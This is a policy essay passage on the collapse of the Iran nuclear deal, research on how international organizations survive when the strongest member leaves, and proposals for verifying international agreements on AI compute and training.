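Most of this growth came after Trump's first term. President Biden took office in January 2021 wanting to return to the deal, but talks in 2021 and 2022 failed. Because the United States had already left once, Iran wanted a guarantee that no later president would leave again, which Biden could not give. Iran also wanted the IAEA to drop an investigation into traces of uranium at places it had never declared. That investigation concerned work Iran had concealed, most of it from before the deal.

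### UN sanctions, strikes and war

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found that Iran was violating its safeguards agreement by failing to cooperate with that investigation. The NPT required this cooperation regardless of the 2015 deal. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites on 13 June, and the United States hit three of them on 22 June. The agency stopped its inspections and withdrew its staff, and in July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation.

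Britain, France and Germany triggered snapback in August 2025, less than two months before their right to use it would have lapsed. Russia and China could not stop it, but they reject the result as invalid. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026) treats the old UN resolutions as applying again from 28 September 2025. The procedure worked as its designers had intended, but by then it had little deterrent value because Iran had already lived under American sanctions for seven years and its main enrichment plants were in ruins.

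Inspections partly recovered that autumn. Iran and the agency agreed on new procedures in Cairo in September. By 19 November, inspectors had returned to many undamaged sites, the IAEA (2025) told its board. The next day the board demanded that Iran account for its uranium stockpile, and Iran declared the Cairo agreement over. The loss was limited because Iran had taken no steps to implement the agreement, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*.

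The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, two days after American–Iranian talks in Geneva that the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, attended as an adviser. A ceasefire followed on 8 April. On 18 June Iran and the United States signed a memorandum giving them 60 days to negotiate a final agreement on the nuclear program and sanctions, but they missed the deadline, according to Xinhua's *Iran's FM says diplomacy still possible if U.S. shows seriousness* (2026). They also interpreted the memorandum differently. Grossi expected his inspectors to visit the enrichment sites under it, but Tehran said visits would come only after a final deal, according to AP's *UN nuclear boss says inspectors will visit Iran sites* (2026).

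### Inspections and treaty membership in late 2026

Inspectors visited only the Bushehr nuclear power plant in the autumn quarter, according to *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026). Iran has declared 22 nuclear facilities, and the IAEA lists 13 that the strikes of June 2025 did not affect, so the loss of access goes well beyond the bombed sites.

Nobody outside Iran knows for certain where its highly enriched uranium is. The Arms Control Association thinks it probably survived the 2025 strikes. Some of it was in tunnels at Isfahan, and satellite images from early 2026 showed regular vehicle traffic at the entrance. Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025, and inspectors planned to visit it the next day, but the bombing began that day. The inspectors still do not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material,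 according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, says the agency cannot demand inspections while it refuses to condemn the attacks (The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026)). Iranian diplomats add that inspectors' findings could help an enemy choose targets. The Jewish Press editorial *Debunking Iran’s Most Recent Nuclear Inspection Stonewall* (2026) counters that openness is the best protection against attack. But in June 2025, Israel and the United States bombed plants that inspectors had been visiting regularly. Still, the attackers did not need inspectors to find Natanz or Fordow, whose locations had been public for years, and a missing stockpile of near-weapons-grade uranium gives them a reason to strike again. Coe and Vaynman's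 model describes Iran's fear that inspections will help its enemies, but that fear is also a convenient excuse for a government with something to hide, and outsiders cannot tell how much of Iran's position is fear and how much is excuse.

In September 2026 the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. The referral probably changed little, since UN sanctions had already returned and Russia can veto new ones. In *Iran Statement at the IAEA BoG on Iran Safeguards Agreement*, Iran's ambassador, Najafi (2026), aligned his government with a joint statement that Russia delivered at the same meeting.

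Iran is still a member of the NPT, and its foreign ministry says it will follow the treaty for as long as it belongs (Zee News, *Is Iran getting closer to its first nuke?*), although the IAEA says Iran has no right to suspend safeguards. By late October lawmakers had registered ten proposals to leave (UA.News, *Iran registers 10 proposals to withdraw from NPT*). The head of parliament's security committee says it will move quickly once the country's leaders decide (Vesti Kavkaza, *Iran ready to expedite legislation on NPT withdrawal*). Other governments can now learn little about Iran's uranium from its membership, but membership still gives the IAEA a legal basis for demanding access. Withdrawal would end that legal basis after three months' notice.

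The treaty's review conference, which normally meets every five years, ended in May 2026 without a final document for the third time in a row. The conference works by consensus, so one objection can block a text. The American withdrawal from the Iran deal cannot explain all three failures. The 2015 conference failed over a proposed Middle Eastern zone free of weapons of mass destruction, two months before the deal existed. In 2022 Russia blocked the text over a Ukrainian nuclear plant that its troops had seized. A failed conference changes no member's obligations, but the 2026 failure left the members without a common response to a new problem, a nuclear-armed member's bombing of safeguarded plants in a member without nuclear weapons.

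### A working restraint, or a postponed program

Defenders of the deal say the withdrawal destroyed a restraint that was working. They can point to more than two years of IAEA reports before it, and to another year in which Iran stayed within the main limits while getting little of the promised trade.

Critics say that the deal only postponed the problem. From 2024 it would have let Iran make parts for up to 200 advanced centrifuges a year of each of two types, and from 2026 it would have let Iran make complete machines. By 2031 Iran could have had a large, legal enrichment industry with no cap on its stockpile of enriched uranium. The deal also put pressure on the IAEA to close its inquiry into past weapons work by the end of 2015, before anyone outside Iran knew about some of the undeclared material.

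The critics are right about what would have happened to Iran's capacity, but the expiry dates do not explain what happened. If everyone had kept the deal, Iran would still be limited today to enriching uranium to 3.67% and stockpiling 300 kg of it, and inspectors could visit Natanz every day. Some monitoring would have continued into the 2040s, and Iran's promise under the NPT not to build a bomb had no end date. No one can know whether Iran would have rushed to build a bomb after 2031, and the other parties would have had until then to negotiate a longer agreement.

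The US withdrawal took away Iran's reward, and Iran had warned in writing how it would respond. The withdrawal was therefore mostly responsible for the first breaches in 2019 and partly responsible for the failure to repair the deal under Biden. It did not force Iran to enrich to 60%, for which Iran had no convincing civilian need, or to obstruct an investigation that a separate treaty required it to assist. Israel and the United States chose to attack in 2025 and again in 2026. The strikes, not the withdrawal, stopped inspections completely, and Iran then chose to keep inspectors out of undamaged sites as well.

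### The seven conditions in 2015 and 2026

| Condition | When the deal began in 2015 | End of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **A danger shown in public** | Present, though Iran had no bomb | Present |
| **Rivals who do not expect to win** | Largely present; years of sanctions and enrichment had ended in stalemate | Doubtful; each side seems to hope that it can outlast the other |
| **A shared interest in keeping others out** | Strong; Russia and China negotiated alongside the West | Weak; Russia sides with Iran at the IAEA |
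| **An input that inspectors can count** | Present | Present, but out of inspectors' reach |
| **Inspection that does not expose the inspected** | Accepted, with a procedure for disputed sites | Absent, in Iran's view |
| **A reward for those who give up the option** | Strong; relief from sanctions | Absent |
| **A dominant state that pays and binds itself** | Weak; one president could reverse the American part | Absent |

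The second condition seems to have failed first. In 2018 the American government believed that pressure would win it more than the deal offered, and it could act on that belief at once because the United States had hardly bound itself. Iran lost its reward within months. The ordinary safeguards inspections required by the NPT continued until the strikes of June 2025. The wider access that Iran had granted under the deal lasted almost three years after the American withdrawal. The European members, Russia and China therefore preserved something of value for a while, but they could not make up for the American sanctions.

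## How institutions fare when the strongest state leaves

After the United States left the Iran nuclear deal, the other members kept parts of it going for several years but could not replace what the United States had withdrawn. Whether institutions usually fare this way matters a good deal for AI, because the United States has most of the leading developers and opposes global rules for them. Scholars have debated the question since the 1970s and now have data on several hundred organizations.

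### Who pays when the leader goes

Charles Kindleberger thought the world economy collapsed in the Great Depression of the 1930s because Britain could no longer stabilize it and the United States would not. Countries benefit from a stable system whether or not they pay for it, so each is tempted to let others pay. Only a very large state gains enough to pay most of the cost itself.

Robert Keohane argued in *After Hegemony* (1984) that institutions can outlast the power that built them. Creating one takes long negotiations between governments that don't know each other's intentions. Once it exists, members can use its rules, staff and flow of information to handle new problems with less effort, so they may keep even a mediocre institution. Duncan Snidal added in 1985 that a smaller group of states can maintain an institution together after the dominant state declines. In his models, that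 decline can even leave everyone better off, because the other states stop relying on the dominant one and start to cooperate.

Suppose an inspection agency costs 60 a year. Nine states gain 8 each from it, and the strongest state gains 40.

| Who is willing to pay | Their total gain | Can they fund the agency? |
|---|---|---|
| All ten states | 112 | Yes |
| The nine, after the strongest leaves | 72 | Yes, at about 6.7 each |
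| Eight of the nine | 64 | Yes, at 7.5 each |
| Seven of the nine | 56 | No |
| Six of the nine | 48 | No |

In this case, the other nine states can fund the agency without the strongest state, but the agency fails if two of them refuse to pay. If the strongest state stayed and paid up to 40, the agency could survive six refusals, because any three of the others could cover the remaining 20.

The example also assumes that the nine still gain 8 each after the strongest state leaves. That is reasonable for an agency that tracks diseases. But if the agency limits weapons, some of the benefit comes from limits on the strongest state. If those limits are worth 3 to each of the others, their gain falls to 5 each, or 45 in total. The agency then costs more than the nine gain from it, however they split the cost.

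Critics of Kindleberger also questioned whether the benefits of cooperation are available to everyone. Members of a trade agreement, for example, can deny its lower tariffs to a country that leaves. Gowa (2011) reviews this and other objections in *Rational Hegemons, Excludable Goods, and Small Groups*.

*Equilibrium Trade Regimes* (Carvalho, Monte and Ornelas 2025) combines the older positions in a model of a trading system whose leading country changes over time. In the model, only a dominant country can replace power politics with rules. Later leaders that are less dominant may still uphold the rules, because they expect to lose the lead one day and will then want protection, but only if the lead changes hands often enough. If the same reasoning applies to AI, a government confident of staying ahead has little reason to accept rules now to gain protection later.

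### The record of several hundred organizations

Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2024) provide the most direct evidence in *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?* They followed 532 organizations from 1909 to 2014 and counted an organization as dead if it fell below three members, held no full meeting for ten years or closed its headquarters. 136 organizations died by this definition. They estimated how a withdrawal changed the risk of death in the following year, controlling for features such as the organization's size, region and purpose.

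| Who left | Risk of death in the following year |
|---|---|
| Any member | No clear change |
| Several members in the same year | No clear change |
| A founding member | About five times higher |
| An economically powerful member | Much lower |

The true figure for founders could be anywhere from about 1.4 to 20 times. Founders may leave because an organization is already failing, as some did before the Warsaw Pact dissolved.

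The result for powerful members is surprising and probably weaker than it looks. Taken literally, the estimate means the risk of dying fell to almost zero, but models of this kind tend to produce such numbers when no organization in a group died in the year examined. Over a longer period, 51 organizations lost an economically powerful member and five of them died. That is a lower share than in the whole sample, but an organization has to survive for a while before anyone can leave it. "Powerful" is also loosely defined, since it includes the three largest economies in any organization, however small.

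According to von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, the United States left 12 organizations between 1919 and 2011, all 12 survived, and it later rejoined six. Their own case studies include an exception, the International Tin Council, which the United States left in 1982. It ended in 1990, mainly because tin prices fell. Even so, the record is fairly reassuring about whether organizations survive a US withdrawal.

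The historical record is less reassuring for security organizations. In *Death of international organizations*, Eilstrup-Sangiovanni (2018) found that 218 of the 561 organizations founded between 1815 and 2005 no longer existed by 2015. This 39% includes organizations that merged or had a successor, which partly explains why it is higher than the other estimate. The organizations that ended had lasted 23 years on average. At any given time, security organizations were about 80% more likely than economic ones to close without a successor, while technical and scientific organizations were about half as likely as economic ones. Organizations with many members also lasted longer, although this may be partly because successful organizations attract members. Major organizations die less often than minor ones, but Dijkstra and Debre (2022), in *The Death of Major International Organizations*, still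 found 21 cases since 1815.

These findings don't give a clear forecast for the IAEA. Its technical work and its membership of about 180 should protect it, but its focus on security may put it at risk. The United States is both a founder and the largest economy, so the two results on important members lead to opposite predictions.

An institution's survival also doesn't show that it still restrains the state that left. Japan announced in 2018 that it would leave the International Whaling Commission, after decades of opposing the commission's ban on commercial whaling. The commission survived and its remaining members agreed more with one another, but Japan resumed commercial whaling. The commission would still count as a success in a dataset that measures success by whether organizations survive.

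### Arrangements that went on without the United States

Twelve countries signed the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement, in 2016. It could take effect only if countries with 85% of the group's combined output ratified it, and the United States had about 60%. The original agreement therefore could not take effect after President Trump withdrew in January 2017. The other eleven countries dropped the 85% rule, suspended 22 provisions, many of them wanted mainly by the United States, and signed a new version in March 2018. Britain joined in 2024. The members did not get the agreed access to the American market, but they still gained from lower tariffs among themselves.

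The United States left the Paris Agreement on climate change in November 2020 and rejoined three months later. No other country left in the meantime. Trump decided in early 2025 to leave again, according to NE Global's *U.S. plans to exit dozens of international organizations*. The remaining members can't reduce American emissions, which are roughly an eighth of the world's carbon dioxide emissions, but their own cuts still help because warming depends on the total.

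Restraint in arms is different, because a country that disarms may become less safe if its rival doesn't. The United States never joined the 1997 convention banning anti-personnel landmines, largely because it wanted mines for the defense of South Korea, and neither did Russia or China. More than 160 countries did join, and they have destroyed over 50 million stockpiled mines. Most of them were willing to give up mines regardless of what the great powers did. But in 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland moved to leave, because they feared an attack by Russia, which had kept its mines.

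People usually cite the League of Nations as a warning about American absence. President Woodrow Wilson was its chief sponsor, but the Senate refused to approve membership, and the League began work in 1920 without the United States. Others partly made up for the country's absence. Britain and France led the organization, and the Rockefeller Foundation, an American charity, paid for much of its health work.

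Enforcement suffered more. When Italy invaded Ethiopia in 1935, League members imposed economic sanctions but left out oil, partly because American companies could have gone on selling it. The sanctions also failed because Britain and France wanted Italy's help against Germany, and Britain kept the Suez Canal open to Italian troopships, though it could have closed it without American help. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas note that the League had 58 members at its peak and 23 when it dissolved in 1946. The departures of Japan, Germany and Italy, the states it most needed to restrain, probably explain its failure better than the absence of the United States.

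### What the other members can replace

It is roughly true that others can replace a departing state's money and expertise but not its restraint, though each part of this claim needs qualifying.

The remaining members can usually replace some of the money. The United States announced in 1995 that it would leave the UN Industrial Development Organization, which lost a quarter of its budget. The organization cut staff and restructured, which persuaded Britain and Germany to stay, and Denmark and Switzerland promised extra contributions. After the United States announced in January 2025 that it was leaving the World Health Organization, the remaining members agreed to raise their mandatory dues by 20%, but they also cut the planned budget by about a fifth.

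Expertise is harder to replace when it is secret. Other countries can train nuclear inspectors, but few have satellites and spies comparable to America's, and inspectors sometimes need a tip from a government to find an undeclared site.

Outside arms control, commodity agreements are the closest parallel for restraint because they also work by limiting what members do. Australia mined about 30% of the world's bauxite, the ore used to make aluminum, and in 1991 it announced that it was leaving the International Bauxite Association. The association dissolved a few years later. The other members were short of money, but more money would not have let them control Australia's output.

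In 1986 observers doubted that the International Coffee Organization's export quotas could work if the United States, which bought a quarter of the world's coffee imports, left. The United States stayed until 1993, by which time the quotas had lapsed. The organization was no longer trying to control the market, so it could survive as a forum without its biggest buyer.

The American exits from the ABM and INF treaties fit this pattern, but they are weak evidence for it because a treaty between two rivals can hardly continue with one. The Iran deal is more informative. The United States was not limiting its own weapons there, yet the other members still could not fill the gap, because Iran needed access to American banks and markets. The distinction between money and restraint is therefore slightly too narrow. Other members can replace what they also have, but not what the departing state alone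 controls, most clearly its own weapons and technology.

A state may also restrain itself without joining a treaty. The United States stopped exporting anti-personnel mines in 1992, five years before the landmine convention, but in November 2024 it agreed to send some to Ukraine. Voluntary restraint can reduce the effect of a state staying out, but other countries can't count on it.

The seventh condition, a dominant state willing to pay and to bind itself, therefore combines two things that can occur separately. An institution can often survive without the strongest state's money. It needs that state to accept limits only if it is meant to limit that state, which explains how the NPT could gain members without limiting the American arsenal.

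### The withdrawals of January 2026

On 7 January 2026 Trump ordered the United States to leave 66 international organizations, 31 of them UN bodies, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Withdraws the United States from International Organizations* (2026). JURIST's *Trump orders US withdrawal from 66 international organizations, including UN climate bodies* (2026) quotes the White House as accusing many of them of promoting "radical climate policies, global governance, and ideological programs".

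The full list of withdrawals appears in the Federal Register's *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026). It includes neither the IAEA nor the OPCW, the chemical weapons inspectorate. The largest departures concern climate, including the UN climate convention and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses the science. Two smaller bodies on the list deal with weapons: the UN Register of Conventional Arms, to which governments report their trade in major arms, and the Science and Technology Center in Ukraine, which began in the 1990s to give former Soviet weapons scientists civilian work.

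Trump did not say why he spared particular organizations. The simplest explanation for sparing the IAEA is that it is useful to Washington, since it checks other countries' nuclear material and requires little of the United States. But Trump also wrote that he was still reviewing further findings from the secretary of state, so the United States could still leave the agency. If it did, the other members could probably cover its share of the regular budget, which is about a quarter. They would find it harder to replace American intelligence and American pressure on governments that obstruct inspectors.

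Past withdrawals suggest that some of these withdrawals may not last. *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas 2026), a policy brief on 488 exits since 1914, describes leaving as often strategic, costly and temporary. Governments often leave to force changes and then return. The brief's publisher, the UN University, is one of the 66 organizations covered by the withdrawal order. Because the order covers all 66 at once and objects to global governance in general, it looks less like bargaining over reforms, so a return may be less likely than the historical rate suggests. A later president could still rejoin many of them.

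### AI bodies without the leading AI country

Washington has applied the same objection to AI. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on how to govern it, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. In February 2026 the Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members by 117 votes to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay opposed. American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favor, as did Russia and China. Lauren Lovelace of the US mission said that "AI governance is not a matter for the U.N. to dictate", according to WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026).

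Although the United States rejects UN rules on AI, it has agreed to talks on AI with China and sent a White House adviser to the first session of the Global Dialogue in Geneva in July 2026. The adviser spoke mostly about adoption and economic growth, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026).

The scientific panel needs American cooperation least, because its job is to summarize evidence, much of which is public. Its first report appeared days before the Geneva meeting. The co-chairs, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, chose not to recommend policies because they thought doing so would politicize the evidence. The panel wrote that policymakers need evidence, but that by the time the evidence is clear "it may be too late to act on ...", according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary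 report on AI governance* (2026).

The earliest evidence would come from tests of unreleased models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI have agreed to let an American government center test their models before release. The UN panel has no comparable access and can't demand it, so it will see only the test results that the companies and the American government choose to share.

The Global Dialogue gives all 193 UN members a place to compare their rules and priorities. The organizers received more than 1,500 written submissions before the Geneva session. Governments were the only group to put building countries' AI capacity first, while most other groups put safety first, according to IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026). Many governments currently want more AI, much as governments in 1955 wanted reactors. This preference has little to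 do with the United States, and it suggests the Dialogue is less likely to produce limits.

China has built its own organization around that demand. In July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to create the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). The founders include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia and Pakistan, but no member of the G7 or the European Union (The Business Times, *Waico*). By November, WAICO had 38 founding members, and China had become the first to ratify the agreement (EconoTimes, *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement*, 2026).

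The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes aims such as cooperation and the "beneficial, safe and fair" development of AI. It does not mention inspections or limits on models. The RCC, a communications body of former Soviet states, lists the new AI body's main functions as common technical standards, systems that work together, and support for open-source software. President Xi Jinping promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026).

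WAICO can do all of this without the United States. If its members adopt Chinese models and technical standards, it could greatly influence the way much of the world uses AI. In this respect it resembles the IAEA of 1957, which attracted members with technology and asked little in return. The IAEA became a serious inspectorate only after both superpowers, which were on its board, wanted one. WAICO has one of the two leading AI powers, China, as a member. It could in principle commit China to something, but China has not proposed that.

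The United States has its own group, Pax Silica, which coordinates supplies of chips, minerals and other materials for AI. It had 24 signatories after a meeting in June 2026. The rivalry between the two groups resembles that of the 1950s, when Washington and Moscow competed to share reactors with friendly countries before they cooperated on safeguards. Kazakhstan has joined both groups, and other countries that both sides are courting may see no reason to choose.

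None of these bodies could limit the most capable AI models without American consent. The UN panel reports that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%. If every country except the United States agreed to limit such machines, the agreement would cover about a quarter of that computing power, or about a tenth if China also stayed out. Such an agreement could still prevent some accidents and misuse, but it would do little about dangers from the most advanced systems, and its members might fear that they were only falling further behind.

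Other countries have some leverage over the United States. The Netherlands makes the machines needed to produce the most advanced chips, Taiwan makes most of those chips, and American companies that sell AI in Europe have to follow European law. But the Netherlands has joined Pax Silica, Taiwan has endorsed its principles, and the EU recently postponed its rules for high-risk AI by 16 months. These governments depend on the United States for security or technology, so they are unlikely to use their leverage to force it to accept limits.

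Even expertise, which other countries could supply in earlier cases, is hard to replace in AI. In *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN’s Vision Entrenches It*, McNeil (2026) argues that the UN's plans to spread AI rely on investment and technical help from the same few companies whose dominance the panel warns about. China can provide an alternative, which probably explains much of WAICO's appeal, but accepting it would mean depending on China instead.

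The best case for the UN bodies comes from Keohane's argument. Joining an institution that already works is easier than building one in a crisis, so the bodies may be worth keeping even if they achieve little for now. The scientific panel's members serve until 11 February 2029, three weeks after the next American president takes office, but the Global Dialogue has a mandate for only one more session, in New York in May 2027.

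## Whether AI development can be inspected

If the United States and China ever agreed to limit AI, each would want to check that the other was keeping its word. Nearly every proposal for verification starts with compute. Code and data fit on a hard drive, and an outsider can't see what an unreleased model can do, but training a frontier model takes thousands of specialized chips running for months. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives the usual reasons for starting with compute: large amounts of it are easy to detect, governments can deny chips to particular buyers, and inspectors can measure the number of operations.

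Training compute is only a proxy for how dangerous an AI system is. Scher and Thiergart explain in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) that an ideal agreement might approve AI systems based on a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe. They settle for limits on training compute because AI safety is still too poorly understood to rely on safety cases.

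### Chips compared with enriched uranium

| | Enriched uranium | AI chips | Trained models |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who can make it** | A few states, in large plants | A few companies, which depend on one Dutch supplier for key machines | Anyone with enough chips and skill |
| **What gives it away** | Radiation and microscopic traces | Power use and heat, but only while running | Almost nothing |
| **Civilian uses** | Mostly reactor fuel and research | Very many | Very many |
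| **If someone takes some** | The accounts come up short | The accounts come up short | The original is still there |
| **Amount needed to do harm** | Roughly fixed by physics | Falls as training methods improve | One copy |

Inspectors could count chips much as they count fuel rods, by comparing a list of serial numbers with what is in the racks. This would not work for models, because IAEA safeguards check whether material is missing, and a thief who copies a model leaves the original in place. Inspectors therefore have to catch a violation before or during training, or monitor the chips that run the finished model.

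Big data centers are hard to hide because they use a lot of electricity and give off heat that infrared cameras can detect from a distance. But climate simulations and financial modeling also use a lot of power, and Ansari found no published estimate of how often inspectors monitoring power use would mistake such work for AI training. An undeclared data center is less suspicious than an undeclared enrichment plant because it may be doing ordinary work for a bank.

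### Why a fixed limit on compute goes out of date

If training a model takes 10²⁶ operations and each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the job takes 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds. To finish in 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, a company would need about 29,000 chips. If each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling, the site needs about 40 megawatts, roughly as much as 30,000 American homes use.

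If training methods became three times as efficient each year, after three years the same result would take a twenty-seventh of the operations, and about 1,070 chips could produce it in 100 days. They would draw 1.5 megawatts, no more than some large office buildings use. Nobody knows whether efficiency will keep improving at that rate, but even half the pace would soon make a fixed limit obsolete. By contrast, the IAEA has used the same figure of 25 kg of uranium-235 for decades.

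Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, suggest that an expert panel should revise the limit regularly, lowering it when a model matches an earlier one's test scores with less compute. But each reduction brings more ordinary computers under inspection. Baker, Kulp and colleagues, whose proposals come next, doubt that anyone can hold back a given capability forever. They think verification should focus on the most advanced AI, so that governments can prepare defenses against new capabilities before they spread.

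### Declared and undeclared computing

In 2023, Mauricio Baker studied nuclear arms control for lessons about AI. He concluded that the problems of checking AI could be reduced to a level that nuclear inspectors had managed, but only with a lot of preparation. One lesson was that inspections must not leak information that endangers a country's security. Leaks of trade secrets mattered too, but less. Another lesson was that governments sometimes accept considerable risk in what they reveal. The United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were, even though this could help an enemy choose targets.

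*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) adapts an IAEA framework to AI. Companies and governments would declare their large computing clusters and what they used them for. Inspectors would then answer four questions.

1. Did the declared work really happen as described?
2. Did it follow the rules?
3. Did the declared data centers do anything else?
4. Are there any hidden data centers, or large numbers of chips scattered among small sites?

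A government that wanted to cheat would choose the method inspectors were least likely to detect. If inspectors had a 90% chance of spotting a false declaration but a 30% chance of finding a hidden data center, the government would build a hidden data center, and the system would have only about a 30% chance of detecting the violation.

At a declared data center, the company might record its code and data and save copies of the model at intervals during training. Inspectors would repeat the calculations from some of these intervals on a separate computer that both sides guard. If the results matched, the company probably did the training it described. The inspectors would then test the finished model against the rules. They would also estimate the site's total computing from power use and other measurements, and subtract the declared work.

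That last step has the same weakness as accounting for plutonium in a large plant. A site with 29,000 of the chips described above performs 10²⁶ operations in 100 days. A 1% error could hide 10²⁴ operations, as many as the biggest training run that one draft treaty would allow. The largest data centers have many more chips, so the same percentage error would hide even more.

Baker and colleagues describe six approaches, each of which could in principle help answer all four questions.

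| Approach | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| **Security features in chips** | Chips run only approved system software and keep signed records of their work | Governments may not trust the chips' makers; insecure chips may need replacing |
| **Network taps** | Devices that both sides have examined copy the data passing between chips, for comparison with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
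| **Sensors** | Meters estimate total computing, and secure computers repeat samples of it | Small violations fit within the margin of error |
| **Whistleblower programs** | Staff report violations confidentially | Depends on how many people know, and how loyal they are |
| **Interviews** | Inspectors question staff and compare their answers | Some people lie convincingly |
| **National intelligence** | Each government spies on the other | Evidence is hard to share with third parties |

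The approaches that rely on people are the most ready, and they have worked before. Defectors revealed the Soviet biological weapons program and much of Iraq's, though only after years of concealment. These approaches may work less well for AI as companies hand more of their research to AI agents, because fewer employees will then know enough to report a violation. According to the Institute for Progress (IFP), more than 1,300 people at frontier AI companies, worried about the same trend for other reasons, signed a letter in July 2026 asking the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination.

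### Oversight, proof and infrastructure

Chinese and Western researchers have also worked on the problem together. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), published by the Safe AI Forum in November, begins with lessons from past cooperation and considers what the two countries could and could not achieve together on verification. It then examines how to turn a broad goal into a concrete claim that someone can check. For example, a promise to develop AI responsibly is too vague to check unless it commits the developer to something specific, such as running a particular test before release.

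Shih and colleagues discuss oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. In oversight, people do the checking, for example through audits and interviews. A proof-based method would use mathematics to show that a claim is true, and an infrastructure-based one would get its evidence from chips and data centers. Shih and colleagues present the three as complementary, and say the mechanisms vary in maturity and need more testing.

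In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by Tsinghua University in Beijing, Dong argues that modern cryptography can prove to an outsider that a calculation took place without revealing a model's weights (the numbers that training produces) or its data. Developers could also keep tamper-evident records of which model ran, what tools it used and what it did. These methods would suit two governments that don't want to show each other their models. However, proving that one calculation took place doesn't rule out others, so the last two of Baker and colleagues' questions remain open.

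Some schemes need supporting tools to close that gap. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, a newsletter article from mid-2026, discusses network taps, power monitors and proofs of erasure. A proof of erasure shows that a computer has wiped its memory, which leaves no room for a hidden program.

### Which IAEA tools carry over

Krawec compared 24 of the IAEA's verification tools with possible equivalents for AI. Many of the agency's tools measure nuclear material and have no direct use here, but several don't depend on radioactivity. Krawec worked out three examples in detail.

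| IAEA tool | Equivalent for AI | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|
| **Database of public information** | A shared collection of company announcements, research papers, leaks and chip shipping records | High; researchers could build it without anyone's permission |
| **Voluntary reporting** | Companies publish more about compute use, incidents and outside audits | Medium; they already publish reports on new models |
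| **Itemized list of material** | Data centers report all their chips and other hardware in confidence | Low; no agency has the power to demand it |

These ratings show what could be done soon, not what would detect cheating. A public database would probably miss a secret government project. The hardware list would be much more useful, but it is rated low because no institution exists to maintain it, not because chips are hard to count. Krawec's broader recommendation may carry over best. The IAEA compares governments' declarations with inspectors' findings and outside reports, so a false declaration has to match both to go undetected.

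### A draft agreement with strict limits

The most detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit whose researchers think that superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every mental task, could cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban all training runs above 10²⁴ operations. It would require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations and leave smaller ones unrestricted. People could keep using existing models.

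The United States and China would lead a council that governs the agreement. Member countries would locate existing chips through intelligence work, company reports, power monitoring and challenge inspections, and would track new ones from the factory. Nobody could keep more computing power outside a monitored site than that of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which were worth about $500,000 in 2025. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the chips at monitored sites. Members could respond to violations with sanctions and, if necessary, by disrupting a dangerous project.

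The limits are very low. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, four times what the agreement would allow. At the chip speed used earlier, 16 unmonitored chips would need about five years to reach the banned level, so the limit on chips helps enforce the ban fairly well. But the same chips would pass 10²² operations, the threshold for requiring approval, in 18 days, so many runs that require approval could take place without monitoring.

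Better methods would also weaken the ban. If efficiency tripled every year, then after a little more than four years a permitted run of 10²⁴ operations could produce a model that once took 10²⁶. Scher and colleagues therefore want to restrict research too, including work on better training algorithms, and would rely partly on interviews and whistleblowers to enforce the restriction. This is probably the hardest part of the agreement to verify, because a few people can develop an algorithm with small experiments that look like ordinary computing.

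Scher and colleagues believe that the agreement would have been technically sufficient in 2025, but that advances in AI could make it less effective. Nobody knows how much training produces dangerous capabilities, so they chose low limits. They concede that the agreement would mean giving up useful technology and the American lead, could leak sensitive information, and might help authoritarian governments. They also think the political will for it doesn't exist. Their case depends on the judgment that racing toward superintelligence is worse, so someone who thinks extinction very unlikely would have little reason to accept these drawbacks.

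### What inspectors might give away

In the transparency–security trade-off, the access needed to catch cheating also helps a rival. AI is an unusual case because an inspector who copies a model's weights has the finished product and can run it on any suitable computer, whereas an inspector who sees a centrifuge hall can't carry off the uranium. Training algorithms are almost as sensitive, since a rival that learned them could build a similar model with less compute.

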